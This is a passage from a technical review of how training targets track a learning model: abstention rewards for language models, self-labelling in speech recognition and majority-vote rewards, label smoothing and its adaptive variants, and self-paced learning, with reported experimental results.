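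Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Large penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, with b rising from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling leaves the break-even point at t. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with thresholds of up to 0.9. On average across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Their reproduction of the earlier method behaved nearly the same at every threshold.

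The experiment also suggests that learning to refuse does little to stop a model from learning answers. With a threshold of 0, meaning the model should answer every question, the RLEC model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to answer. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. The training mix may have helped, because a tenth of the prompts had a threshold of 0, so the model kept practising answering.

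The models still answered too often at high thresholds, as the 81% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 shows. The problem was worst on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. There the larger RLEC model averaged −0.13 across thresholds and an RLCR model averaged −0.31, while abstaining on every question would have scored 0. On all the benchmarks pooled, RLEC scored higher than RLCR at the larger model size (0.261 against 0.236) but lower at the smaller (0.214 against 0.235). Under the rule, abstaining has the better expected score when the model's chance of being right is below the threshold, but the model must still estimate that chance. He and colleagues didn't test whether the model stopped abstaining on particular questions as it learned to answer them.

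### Collapse into constant abstaining

Both approaches work only while the policy keeps attempting questions. If every rollout in a group abstains, KARL and REIN classify the question as unknown because no rollout answered it correctly. All the abstentions then earn the same reward, so the reward provides no gradient. The threshold rule also provides no gradient in this case, because it gives every abstention 0. Even if training on other questions has taught the model the answer, it never gives that answer and so never earns the reward for it.

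Gao and colleagues found that with TruthRL's fixed reward and a batch size of 64, the model quickly came to abstain on every question and stopped learning. They attribute the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always give abstaining a positive advantage.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, which look up information in several steps before answering. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, so refusing should earn more on average than answering only when the chance of success is below 5%. An agent trained with no reward for refusing got 49% of questions right, while one trained with the 0.05 reward refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. It helps to explain this result that rewards are scaled within each group of rollouts,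 so in a group without right answers, a refusal worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 1. At that refusal rate, fewer than 2% of 16-rollout groups would contain an attempt to answer.

KARL's reward doesn't prevent the collapse by itself. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, it produces the same advantages as the fixed reward, again because of the scaling. The advantages differ only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When used with Llama from the start of training, KARL's reward gave 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong answers, close to the fixed reward's 34.9% and 11.5%.

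Most of KARL's gain in right answers came from splitting training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. Two-stage training gave 42.7% right answers and 16.7% wrong. A run that stayed in the first stage got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong, so the second stage lowered wrong answers by about 15 points and right answers by about 8.

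The model can also collapse in the opposite direction and stop abstaining completely. This happened when the first stage gave no credit for abstaining on any question, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there were no abstentions to reward. Training only on easy questions had nearly the same effect, with an abstention rate of 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' AWA-RL method adjusts a search agent's refusal reward during training. They first measure the agent's success rate p on each training question and set a base reward for refusing of 1 − p^γ, treating any p below 0.05 as 0.05. At γ = 0.2, refusing gives a higher average reward than answering when p is below about 25%. They then compare the share of rollouts that refuse with the share expected from these success rates. The refusal reward rises if the agent refuses too rarely and falls if it refuses too often, to as low as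 −1, compared with 0 for a wrong answer. A moving average, rounded to steps of 0.1, prevents chance variation between batches from changing the reward.

The agent trained from scratch with γ = 0.2 refused 25% of questions and got 46% right. When it answered, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent with no refusal reward. Adjusting the refusal reward mattered much less when the agent had first learned to search by imitating 5,000 successful examples from a stronger model. In that case, even a fixed refusal reward of 0.2 caused no collapse, and the agent refused 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right. AWA-RL refused a similar share, 22.5%, and got 50.9% right.

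AWA-RL updates only part of its target. It measures the success rates once, before abstention training, and uses them for both the base reward and the expected refusal rate. If the agent improves and refuses less often than the old estimates predict, the method raises the reward for refusing and pushes the agent back towards its earlier caution. The 16 rollouts that GRPO already generates for each question could supply newer estimates without extra sampling.

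## Labels that a model makes for itself while it trains

The abstention rewards in the previous section stay current because GRPO produces new rollouts at every step, but they still require known answers to compare the rollouts with. Without known answers, a trainer can use the model's own output as the target and renew it as the model changes, so the target never lags behind the model. However, the target can become self-confirming, because training makes the model's output more likely whether or not it is right, and the next target is then more likely to repeat it.

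### Pseudo-labelling in speech recognition

In pseudo-labelling, a model trained on a small labelled set labels a larger unlabelled one, and training continues on both. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes the standard form, which keeps only labels with confidence above a threshold, retrains, and repeats. Confident mistakes pass this filter. *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "confirmation bias", meaning that the student model repeatedly overfits to its teacher's wrong labels.

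Early systems labelled the whole dataset, trained a new model on it, and then labelled it again. Speech researchers later made the process continuous, so that the model supplies its own labels while it trains. *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 860 hours of untranscribed English speech and either 100 or 10 hours of transcribed speech. The model splits a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability distribution over the letters and a "blank" symbol. A soft label consists of these full distributions, while a hard label is the transcription left after choosing the most probable symbol in each frame and dropping repeats and blanks.

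They expected soft labels to work better because soft labels carry more information, but training became unstable. In the typical failure, the probability of a blank rose in every frame until the model produced empty transcriptions for all the unlabelled speech. Its loss on that speech was then zero, because the labels were blank too. Meanwhile, the model kept memorising the human transcriptions.

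To steady training, the system keeps a cache of recordings with labels produced by earlier states of the model. After training on a cached recording, it swaps that recording for a newly labelled one with a set probability, usually 0.1. On average, a label stays in the cache for about 1,000 training steps on unlabelled speech if the cache holds 100 recordings, and 10,000 if it holds 1,000. The table gives the share of words the model gets wrong on the harder of two test sets.

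| Labels for the unlabelled speech | 100 hours transcribed | 10 hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 58.4% |
| Hard, cache of 100 | 8.2% | not reported |
| Hard, cache of 1,000 | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| Soft, cache of 1,000 | 9.5% | training failed |
| Soft and hard combined | 8.7% | 20.4% |

The smaller cache worked better with hard labels, so renewing the labels more slowly made results worse. But training diverged when the smaller cache was used with soft labels. Penalties meant to discourage the model from predicting blanks slowed the divergence but did not prevent it.

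Training on soft labels from a fixed teacher never collapsed, but it produced a weaker model. After two rounds in which each finished model taught a new one, the error rate on a development set was 12.8 to 13.4%, compared with 9.0% for continuously renewed soft labels with the large cache. Continuous renewal therefore reduced errors substantially here, provided that training did not collapse.

Reusing old labels can be riskier than making new ones. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, skipped the usual first stage of training on human transcriptions alone, so more than 90% of the words in the earliest pseudo-labels were wrong. Training diverged when the system kept reusing these labels from the cache, but succeeded when it relabelled each cached recording every time it was used, reaching an error rate of 15.3% on clean speech with 10 hours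 of transcribed training data. Their final method measures how much a recording's label has changed since it was last stored and uses this to decide how often to replace the recording. They also found that a cache, or labels from a moving average of the model, could stabilise training but not fully prevent collapse.

### Majority votes as rewards

Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a method from 2025, applies pseudo-labelling to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The policy samples several responses to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Each new group of responses produces a new label.

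At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. The labels also improved, because a better policy's majority answer is more often right. With longer training, performance suddenly collapsed. The policy had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which earns full reward because all the responses agree.

SRT's developers also tried a fixed teacher. They stored majority answers from the initial model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained against them throughout. Training was much more stable than with renewed labels and reached similar accuracy. So although SRT's labels improved during training, renewing them brought no clear advantage, unlike in speech recognition. The speech experiments don't isolate the effect of renewing labels, however, because their fixed-teacher runs also restarted the model from scratch in each round.

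Restricting SRT to the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is more often right, prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with true answers.

Results with other models have been worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority-vote rewards gave a lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised for mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The method failed entirely with other models.

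### How a wrong majority confirms itself

Suppose a policy gives a certain wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With nine rollouts, the wrong answer wins the vote in 73% of groups. In those groups it gets a reward of 1 and the right answer gets 0, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely. The other 27% of groups have the opposite effect, but on balance the wrong answer becomes more likely. Once its probability reaches 80%, it wins the vote in 98% of groups, and there is almost no chance that further training will make the right answer the majority again.

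*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives the general result that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose that the leading answer to every problem has 60% of the probability and one other answer has the rest. Suppose also that the leading answer is right for 70% of problems and the other answer is right for the remaining 30%. A single response is then right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). If training drives every leading answer to 100%, accuracy rises to 70%, even though the policy can no longer solve the other 30% of problems. Taking a vote among the initial model's responses would give the same 70% without any training. Training can exceed 70% only if practice on some problems teaches the policy how to solve others.

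Training with SRT directly on a set of test problems, without their answers, gave only modest gains over voting with the untrained model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, and its performance didn't collapse. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, the gradient is zero, so training on a small set stops by itself and the wrong answers the model has settled on by then remain.

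### Confidence targets taken from the votes

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, extend the idea to stated confidence. Their method, Test-Time Calibration Learning, adapts a model to a set of test questions without seeing the answers. The model produces 32 responses to each question, each with a final answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. There are two rewards:

- An answer gets 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.
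- A confidence c gets −(c − q)², where q is the share of responses that gave the same answer.

The first reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the second affects only the confidence tokens. The second reward is a Brier penalty with the vote share in place of the true outcome. The model therefore maximizes it by stating how often it gives an answer, which may be very different from how often that answer is right.

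If the vote shares come from the current rollouts, the two rewards reinforce each other. The first makes the responses agree more, which raises q, and the second then raises the stated confidence towards q. Zhang and colleagues show four AIME 2024 questions on which Qwen3-4B's responses increasingly settled on a wrong answer while its confidence rose towards 1. These targets were up to date with the model's behaviour, but they became less accurate as training went on because agreement among its responses no longer indicated that they were correct.

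The full method takes both targets from a cache. Before training, it stores the distribution of the initial model's answers to each question in the cache. The cache stays fixed during each epoch (one pass through the questions), then becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the distribution just observed.

With the full method, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 20.4% to 28.3%, and its average stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.33. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.739 to 0.065. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0 is perfect.

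An ablation replaced the vote share with a cruder confidence target of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. AMC is another set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, 0-or-1 target | Accuracy, vote share | ECE, 0-or-1 target | ECE, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 74.4% | 77.8% | 0.158 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.595 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 10.9% | 10.6% | 0.836 | 0.155 |
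| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 72.5% | 80.6% | 0.249 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 31.3% | 30.8% | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 15.5% | 14.8% | 0.751 | 0.190 |

The vote share gave much better calibration in every row, with little difference in accuracy except on AMC. The calibration gap was widest on the tests where the models were usually wrong, because the cruder target trains them to put full confidence in the majority answer, which on those tests is mostly wrong. But this ablation changes only the form of the target, not its age. The direct evidence for the cache comes from the four questions on which training without it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't report overall scores with and without the cache, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

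### Does the delay remove the error?

The arithmetic suggests that the cache only slows the error down. In the earlier problem, 60% of the initial responses give the wrong answer, so the cached majority is wrong and the first reward favours that answer from the first epoch. Even if the policy switches to that answer completely at once, the wrong answer's cached share after e epochs is 1 − 0.4 × 0.99^e. After 40 epochs, the number used for AIME, this is 0.73, whereas without the cache the confidence target would already be 1. The right target for a wrong answer is 0, so the cache has prevented a good part of the damage to calibration, but the policy still gives the wrong answer. The cached share would pass 0.95 after about 207 epochs.

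About two-thirds of the cached distribution still comes from the initial model after 40 epochs, and about 90% does after the 10 epochs used for factual questions, so in practice the method is closer to SRT's stored labels than to continuous relabelling. Its good calibration probably comes largely from the initial model's vote shares, which are informative because a model's answers tend to vary more on questions it gets wrong.

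Zhang and colleagues prove that their calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's vote share and its true chance of being right. This bound is useful when the gap is small. If a policy gives wrong answers unanimously, the gap is 1 and the bound is 2. Squared error can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case, which is the one the cache was designed for.

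Delay also lets the target go out of date. If the policy somehow learned to answer the example problem correctly every time, the cached majority answer would still be wrong for another 19 epochs, and the reward would keep favouring it. Confidence targets can also lag. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the adapted Qwen3-8B was right 89% of the time but stated an average confidence of 77%, as one would expect if its targets reflected the weaker initial model. However, the same model was overconfident on AIME 2024, so lag can't be the whole explanation.

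Delay helps most against errors that training itself introduces. If a policy starts giving the same answer to every problem, it gets full reward under labels made from its current responses but gains nothing under stored labels, because its answer matches very few of them. Delay does not correct a label that was wrong when the model made it, which is why the poor early labels in Berrebbi and colleagues' experiment did more harm when the system kept them.

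Another approach is to trust narrow majorities less. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the full distribution of answers instead of only the most common one, and penalises all the responses to a question when agreement is low. This should help when a wrong answer wins by a few votes, but a wrong answer that most responses share would still look trustworthy.

### What known answers add

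If a trainer knows the right answer to the example problem, the vote no longer matters. The right answer gets a reward of 1 even though only 40% of responses give it, and training makes it more likely as long as the policy produces it occasionally.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained models with RLCR, the Brier-score method from the previous section, using the true answers to the test questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B reached 47.9%, compared with 28.3% for the method without answers, and Qwen3-8B reached 61.7%, compared with 30.8%. Because these models had trained on the test questions, their scores don't measure performance on new ones. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so the gap suggests that the models trained without answers sometimes produced correct ones, which training on the majority vote then made less likely.

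*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that, for some combinations of model and subject, training still worked when a moderate share of outside labels were wrong, while rewards based only on the model's own output mostly failed. One likely reason is that random errors in outside labels seldom match the model's most common wrong answer, whereas a wrong majority vote among the model's own answers always does.

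Having true labels for some examples doesn't necessarily keep the model's own labels for the rest from getting worse. The speech models that collapsed into blanks were training on correct human transcriptions throughout, and memorised them. A small labelled set can be more useful if the model never trains on it. In the SRT experiments, accuracy on a held-out 1% of the training problems was enough to show when to stop training, because performance peaked at almost the same step on every test set.

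## Label smoothing and its constant amount of doubt

A model can become overconfident even when every label is correct. An ordinary label gives the labelled class a probability of 1, so training keeps raising the model's confidence on its training examples, even after its accuracy on new examples has stopped improving. Label smoothing counters this by adding a fixed amount of doubt to every label. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, and Müller, Kornblith and Hinton showed in 2019 that it can improve calibration.

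With K classes and smoothing strength e, the target assigns probability 1 − e + e/K to the labelled class and e/K to each other class. With four classes and e = 0.1, these are 0.925 and 0.025. The gradient on the labelled class's logit is the model's probability for that class minus the target's. If the model's probability is 0.60, the gradient is −0.325 and training raises the logit. At 0.98 the gradient is +0.055, so training lowers it. With an unsmoothed label, the gradient at 0.98 would be −0.02, and training would still raise the logit.

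A smoothed label can't go stale in the strict sense, because the rule that sets it doesn't refer to the learner, but the right amount of doubt depends on how accurate the learner is. Confidence of 0.925 suits a model that gets 92.5% of similar new examples right. It is too high for a model that gets 70% right, as one might early in training, and too low for a model that gets 99% right. A constant amount of doubt therefore suits the learner only at some stages of training and on some examples.

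### The best attainable prediction

Suppose that the true probability of class k for a given input is π. This can be less than 1 if, for example, a photograph is blurred and people label it differently. Averaged over the possible labels, the smoothed target for class k is

π(1 − e + e/K) + (1 − π)e/K = (1 − e)π + e/K.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so this is the best prediction under the smoothed loss, as *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) shows. It is lower than the true probability π by e(π − 1/K). The model is therefore underconfident about any class whose true probability is above 1/K, which includes the most probable class unless all classes are equally likely. The shortfall grows with the true probability. In the four-class example, a certain class gets 0.925 and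 a class with a true probability of 0.6 gets 0.565. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) notes that, because the best prediction differs from the true probabilities, label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule, whereas ordinary cross-entropy is.

Ordinary cross-entropy has this advantage only with unlimited data. A large network can memorise a finite training set and become nearly certain of every label in it, while still getting many new examples wrong. Smoothing improves calibration when the underconfidence it adds offsets this overconfidence, but the amount of overconfidence changes during training.

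### Smoothing on a schedule

One response is to change the smoothing strength at a time chosen in advance. In *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier for 90 epochs on dog breeds and bird species. They used a strength of 0.4 at first and switched to ordinary labels after a chosen epoch. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

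| When smoothing was on | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| First 20 epochs | 83.2 | 76.6 |
| First 40 epochs | 83.9 | 77.5 |
| First 80 epochs | 83.1 | 77.1 |
| Throughout | 82.8 | 77.0 |

All seven switching points they tried beat constant smoothing on dogs, and six did on birds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gain was at most 0.3 points.

Setting such a schedule means predicting when the model will stop benefiting from the added doubt, and researchers disagree on whether smoothing should increase or decrease during training. *Rethinking Label Smoothing on Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) lowers the strength by a fixed amount each epoch. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, raise it steadily, which they say makes training more stable. The dog and bird results favour removing smoothing, but they measure accuracy. Improving calibration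 could well require the opposite, since overconfidence tends to grow late in training.

### Smoothing that follows the model

Label relaxation keeps a fixed rule but removes the downward push on confident predictions. *probly* (2026) defines the loss as zero when the labelled class has a probability of at least 1 − α, and otherwise as the KL divergence from the nearest acceptable distribution. With α = 0.1, a model that gives the labelled class a probability of 0.98 gets no gradient. This avoids forcing the model to be underconfident, but it also doesn't correct the model if the probability should be 0.92.

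*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods that set the smoothing from the model's current output. Online Label Smoothing spreads the doubt according to the model's average predictions instead of evenly. (The confidence loss for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels also mixes labels with the model's own predictions.) Another method smooths most when the prediction has low entropy, which is when the model is most confident.

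Yang and colleagues argue that variational learning makes it unnecessary to choose such a rule. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the parameters. Variational learning looks for a probability distribution over settings and minimises the average loss across it. For logistic regression, a two-class model that turns a score f into a probability σ(f), they prove that a training step on the centre of this distribution equals an ordinary step with the label y replaced by y + ε, where

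ε = σ(score at the centre) − average of σ(f) over the distribution.

Suppose the score is 2 at the centre and has a standard deviation of 1. The prediction at the centre is 0.88 and the average prediction is about 0.84, so ε is 0.04. If the label is 0, the target softens to 0.04. If the label is 1, the target becomes 1.04, which pushes confidence up harder than an ordinary label does. The method therefore softens labels that contradict the model and sharpens those that agree.

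This should help most when some labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues tested that case with IVON, a variational optimiser for neural networks, for which the formula holds approximately. When they changed 20% of CIFAR-100's training labels to the next class in the list, IVON was 9.1 points more accurate than the best fixed smoothing strength. IVON also adds other kinds of noise to training, so adaptive smoothing may not explain the whole gain. Yang and colleagues report accuracy rather than calibration error.

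On handwritten digits, IVON changed the labels most for unclear or atypical examples. The entropy rule does nearly the reverse, smoothing most where the model is confident. IVON addresses wrong labels and the entropy rule addresses overconfidence, so you can't tell from the word "adaptive" alone which examples should get more doubt.

### FeDLaS

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, try to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Their method, FeDLaS, multiplies the base smoothing strength for each example by

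2 / (1 + exp(−βψγ)),

which lies between 0 and 2. Here γ measures how strongly the example activates the network's last layer of features, in standard deviations from a moving average. Bahavan and colleagues use it as a proxy for confidence. Because the average moves during training, γ compares each example with the current model's usual response.

The gate ψ is either +1 or −1, and a small network computes it from the logits. A value of +1 gives strongly activating examples more smoothing to counter overconfidence, and −1 gives them less to counter underconfidence. The constant β sets the sensitivity and was 4 in the experiments with standard smoothing. With that setting, for an example one standard deviation above average, the gate either nearly doubles the smoothing (a multiplier of 1.96) or almost removes it (0.04).

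The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on three sets of small photographs for networks of 50 and 101 layers. The last column is for temperature scaling, which takes a network trained on ordinary labels and divides all its logits by one number chosen on held-out examples.

| Images, layers | Ordinary labels | Fixed smoothing | FeDLaS | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
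| Tiny-ImageNet, 101 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 101 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 0.136 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, 101 | 0.129 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.031 |

FeDLaS had a lower error than fixed smoothing in four of the six rows. It also did better in three of four tests on aircraft and bird photographs, though each test used a single training run. The largest reduction in those tests was from 0.205 to 0.124. Average accuracy on the small photographs hardly changed (79.6% against 79.7%).

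Temperature scaling beat FeDLaS in four of the six rows, so measuring the finished model once can provide much of the benefit of adjusting the target at every step. But temperature scaling can't treat examples differently, which may be why FeDLaS did much better on CIFAR-10.

The gate receives no information about which examples are over- or underconfident, so only the results can show whether it distinguishes them. Bahavan and colleagues split the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts. On CIFAR-100, applying FeDLaS to margin-based smoothing, which penalises only large gaps between logits, reduced the overconfident part by 13% and the underconfident part by 10%. The gate seems to help in both directions, but the effect is modest.

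### Fine-tuned language models

In a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. With 256,000 tokens and e = 0.1, the labelled token gets a target of just over 0.9 and each of the others gets about 0.0000004.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to make it overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models with and without smoothing of 0.1. After training on the Tulu3 instruction dataset, the models had these calibration errors on MMLU:

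| Model | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Accuracy changed by no more than half a point. Smoothing helped Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less than the 8-billion one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to large vocabularies combined with small hidden layers. They prove an upper limit on the length of the logit vector, which grows with the square root of the hidden layer's width. A narrow model therefore can't concentrate its probability as sharply on one token among very many. This limits how overconfident it can become, so smoothing, which only penalises overconfidence, has little to correct.

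The results for Gemma-2-2B are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a narrow hidden layer, yet it was the most overconfident of the three and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma 2 caps its logits. But by their formula, smaller logits should make overconfidence harder. The vocabulary explanation remains plausible for the small Llama models, but it doesn't predict in general which models smoothing will help.

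Overconfidence also depends on what the model can already answer. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort multiple-choice questions by whether Llama-3-8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures. When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions the two rose together. Most of the overconfidence therefore comes from labels for questions the model could already answer, where labels are least needed.

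Their method, CogCalib, therefore smooths only the examples that the model currently knows. It counts an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, and at regular intervals it resets the threshold to the value that best separates right from wrong answers on a separate set of questions. This keeps the target current without sampling several answers to every training question. The calibration errors were:

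| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | CogCalib with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, small | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. To check whether the selection mattered, Wang and colleagues also tried smoothing every example, and smoothing a random selection of the same size as the known set. Both lowered accuracy and gave worse calibration than CogCalib. This is better evidence for following the learner than a comparison with ordinary labels, because it separates the benefit of choosing the right examples from the benefit of smoothing.

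### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to reject.

Xia and colleagues found that smoothing made this ranking worse in image classification and in labelling the pixels of street scenes. This can happen even though the best attainable prediction, (1 − e)π + e/K, keeps probabilities in their original order, because a real model fits some examples better than others. Compared with an ordinary label, smoothing adds e(π − 1/K) to the gradient on the model's top logit, where π is the true probability that the top answer is right. In the four-class example, two equally confident predictions might have a 95% and a 50% chance of being right.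 Smoothing adds 0.07 to the gradient for the first and only 0.025 for the second, so it lowers the model's confidence more in the prediction that is more likely to be right.

To test this on unfamiliar inputs, Xia and colleagues combined ordinary photographs with sketches of the same objects and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. With ordinary labels, 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches were wrong. With smoothing of 0.1, the error rates were 2.3% and 17.8%. Smoothing also increased the number of sketches accepted, although the model was worse at recognising them.

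*MaxSup* changes the training loss to address part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues show that smoothing penalises the correct class's logit even when the model ranks another class higher. They call this "error amplification", though smoothing only weakens the correction. In the four-class example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.20, the upward push on its logit falls from 0.80 to 0.725. MaxSup instead penalises whichever logit is currently highest, so its target changes with the model's predictions. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 76.9% under ordinary smoothing to 77.7%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered ECE from 0.158 to 0.145, but its log loss, a proper score, was worse (1.77 against 1.48). These results don't show whether it repairs the ranking.

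Xia and colleagues found that logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva presented in 2024, repairs most of a smoothed model's ranking of answers by confidence without retraining. The method divides the logits by a measure of their size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. In smoothed models, wrong answers tend to have a higher top logit than right answers assigned the same probability, so the division lowers their scores. Normalisation made little difference to models trained on ordinary labels, which lack this pattern. The new score is useful for deciding which answers to reject, but it isn't a probability, so a user who also needs calibrated confidence must convert it using held-out examples.

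## Self-paced learning and its rising difficulty threshold

CogCalib uses a loss threshold to decide which labels to smooth, while self-paced learning uses one to decide which examples to train on. The labels stay fixed, but each example counts only while the learner fits its label well enough, so the part of the target that depends on the learner's ability is the example's weight.

Self-paced learning grew out of curriculum learning, which presents training examples from easy to hard. A person usually has to rank the examples first, and what looks easy to a person may be hard for the model. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, ranked the examples by the model's losses instead.

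### The selection rule

Let L_i be the loss on example i, and let v_i be 1 if the trainer uses the example and 0 if not. Leaving aside an ordinary penalty on the model's parameters, the method minimises

Σ v_i L_i − λ Σ v_i

over both the parameters and the weights v. The first term alone would be smallest if the trainer used no examples, so the second gives a credit of λ for each one used. Example i contributes v_i(L_i − λ), which is negative when L_i is below λ. The best choice is therefore to train on an example if its loss is below λ and to leave it out if its loss is above.

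Suppose five examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.0. At λ = 1 the trainer uses the first three, and at λ = 2 the first four. If the loss is cross-entropy, the trainer uses an example at λ = 1 only when the model gives its label a probability above 37%, and at λ = 2 when that probability is above 14%.

Training alternates between choosing the weights from the current losses and updating the parameters on the chosen examples. The trainer then raises λ and repeats. Later papers call λ the "age" parameter because raising it admits harder examples as the model matures. In the original experiments, λ started high enough to admit more than half of the examples and grew by 30% each round until it admitted all of them. If the five losses above never changed and λ started at 1, the fourth example would enter training after two increases and the fifth after five.

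Because the last rounds use every example, selection changes only the path that training takes. That path matters when ordinary training can get stuck. Kumar and colleagues tested this by classifying DNA sequences by short patterns whose positions were unknown. Ordinary training got stuck at 50% test error in 18 of 100 runs, compared with one for self-paced training. The benefit was smaller on handwritten digits. Self-pacing improved the best test error for one of four pairs of digits and matched it for the others, but training took 53 minutes on average instead of 18.

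### Current weights and a preset pace

The trainer recomputes the weights from current losses in every round, so they stay close to the learner's present ability. But the trainer fixes the schedule for the threshold λ before training starts, which makes the schedule a forecast of how fast the learner will become ready for harder examples. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) also classes the growing share of examples as essentially a predefined schedule.

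The right forecast of a learner's progress varies with the model and dataset. *Leveraging Self-Paced Curriculum Learning for Enhanced Modality Balance in Multimodal Conversational Emotion* (2026) trains models to recognise emotions from speech, text and video, and multiplies the threshold by a constant every epoch. It sets the constant by trial, from a range of 1.05 to 1.4, because different models and datasets converged at different rates. A tenfold rise in the threshold takes 48 epochs at 1.05 and 7 at 1.4.

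Recomputing the weights corrects some forecasting errors. If training on the three easiest examples lowers the loss on the fourth from 1.6 to 0.95, the fourth joins while the threshold λ is still 1. A learner that improves faster than expected is therefore not held back much. Recomputing doesn't correct for a learner that improves more slowly than expected, because λ rises anyway and admits examples that the learner can't yet fit.

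### A cap on the loss

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, worked out what the method minimises while λ stays fixed. With the best weight, an example contributes L_i − λ if its loss is below λ and 0 otherwise. Both cases equal min(L_i, λ) − λ, so the total for n examples is

Σ min(L_i, λ) − nλ.

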